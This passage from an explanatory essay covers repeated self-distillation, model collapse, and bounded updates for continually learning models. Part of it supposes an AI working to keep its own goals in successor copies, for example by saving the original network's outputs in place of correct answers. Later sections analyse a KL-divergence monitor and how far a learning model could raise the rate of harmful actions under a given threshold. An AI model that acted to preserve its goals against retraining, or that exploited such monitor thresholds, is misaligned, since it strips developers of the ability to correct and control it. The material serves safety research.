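where c is positive and depends on the tolerance. If c is 1, a pattern with d = 9 keeps 90 percent of its strength in each round, while one with d = 1 keeps half. After five rounds, the first still has 59 percent of its strength and the second has 3 percent. In the full theory, c changes from round to round. Eventually the remaining outputs are so small that a student can output zero everywhere and stay within the tolerance, and every later student does the same. If the tolerance were exactly zero, each student would copy its teacher's training outputs perfectly and there would be no drift.

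Losing weak patterns can be useful at first, because some of them are noise. When Mobahi and colleagues distilled image classifiers repeatedly, accuracy on new images rose for a few rounds and then fell. An AI that judged its copies by accuracy might accept the early rounds, even though each one moved the copies further from the original. If its concern for the hospital in a drought was one of the weak patterns, it would be among the first to be lost.

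Later theory shows that decline is avoidable if students also learn from the correct answers. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) proves that, in linear regression, more rounds never hurt if each round uses the best balance between the teacher's outputs and the correct answers. On real datasets, repeated distillation reduced the error by up to 47 percent. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) extends the result to more general data and shows that the best balance sometimes gives the teacher's outputs a negative weight.

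These results concern accuracy, and the correct answers may not reflect the AI's goals. To preserve its choices, the AI could save the original network's outputs and use them in place of the correct answers. Suppose each student learns equally from the original and from the previous copy, with c still equal to 1. The pattern with d = 1 would then settle at a third of its original strength instead of fading to zero, so the copies would stop drifting but would still differ from the original.

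### When models learn from their own outputs

Language models usually learn from sampled text instead of a teacher's exact output probabilities, which adds another source of drift. Suppose the AI chooses an unusual repair 1 percent of the time, and its successor trains on 100 of its decisions. The chance that none of them shows that repair is 37 percent. If the successor then never chooses it, later successors can't learn it from the records.

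Model collapse is the decline of models trained repeatedly on model outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear, sometimes within a few generations. In one theoretical result, a model that learns only from its predecessors' outputs ends up always giving the same answer. The chance that a particular answer becomes the only one equals its original probability, so the unusual repair would have a 1 percent chance.

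Keeping enough human-made data in every round helps prevent collapse. Xie and Hu report that even a small share of model outputs can cause collapse, whereas Dang and colleagues found none in their regression model. The results may differ because Dang and colleagues assume an ideal balance of data, which language model developers would have to find by trial and error. Most research on collapse measures quality and variety, and Xie and Hu list as an open question whether a model's behavioral traits would last through several rounds of distillation.

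### Limits on how far a model may move

Developers usually test a model and then keep its weights fixed while people use it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the test results therefore apply until the next update. Under continual learning, a model would keep changing as it worked, so the tested version would soon be out of date.

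*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from the research group Aether, argues that continually learning models should have bounded updates, meaning they can't move arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. One reason is that a model's work could reward bad habits, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. A model might also reflect on its goals, reinterpret them, and store its conclusions. The post acknowledges that some of the hardest tasks, such as cancer research, may require unbounded updates, and that competition could push companies to release models without limits on their updates.

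A follow-up post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, suggests one way to set a bound. While the learning model writes a response, a program adds up the model's KL divergence from the tested version. If the total passes a threshold, the tested version takes over. Training under this rule might teach the model to depart from the tested version only where its new knowledge matters most.

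The threshold would have to be very low to prevent rare but serious actions. Suppose the tested version takes a harmful action in one response in a million. If the threshold allows an expected divergence of 1 over a whole response, with the learning model's probabilities first, the learning model could take that action in about 9.5 percent of its responses. Even a threshold of 0.01 would allow it in about 0.16 percent, roughly 1,600 times as often as before.

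The follow-up post also recommends making updates reversible and testing how a model changes over time as well as how it behaves at one moment. Developers could put copies through long simulated periods of work and train another model to predict how each would change. But small differences in experience might lead two copies to behave very differently, so the simulations could miss how the real model changes.
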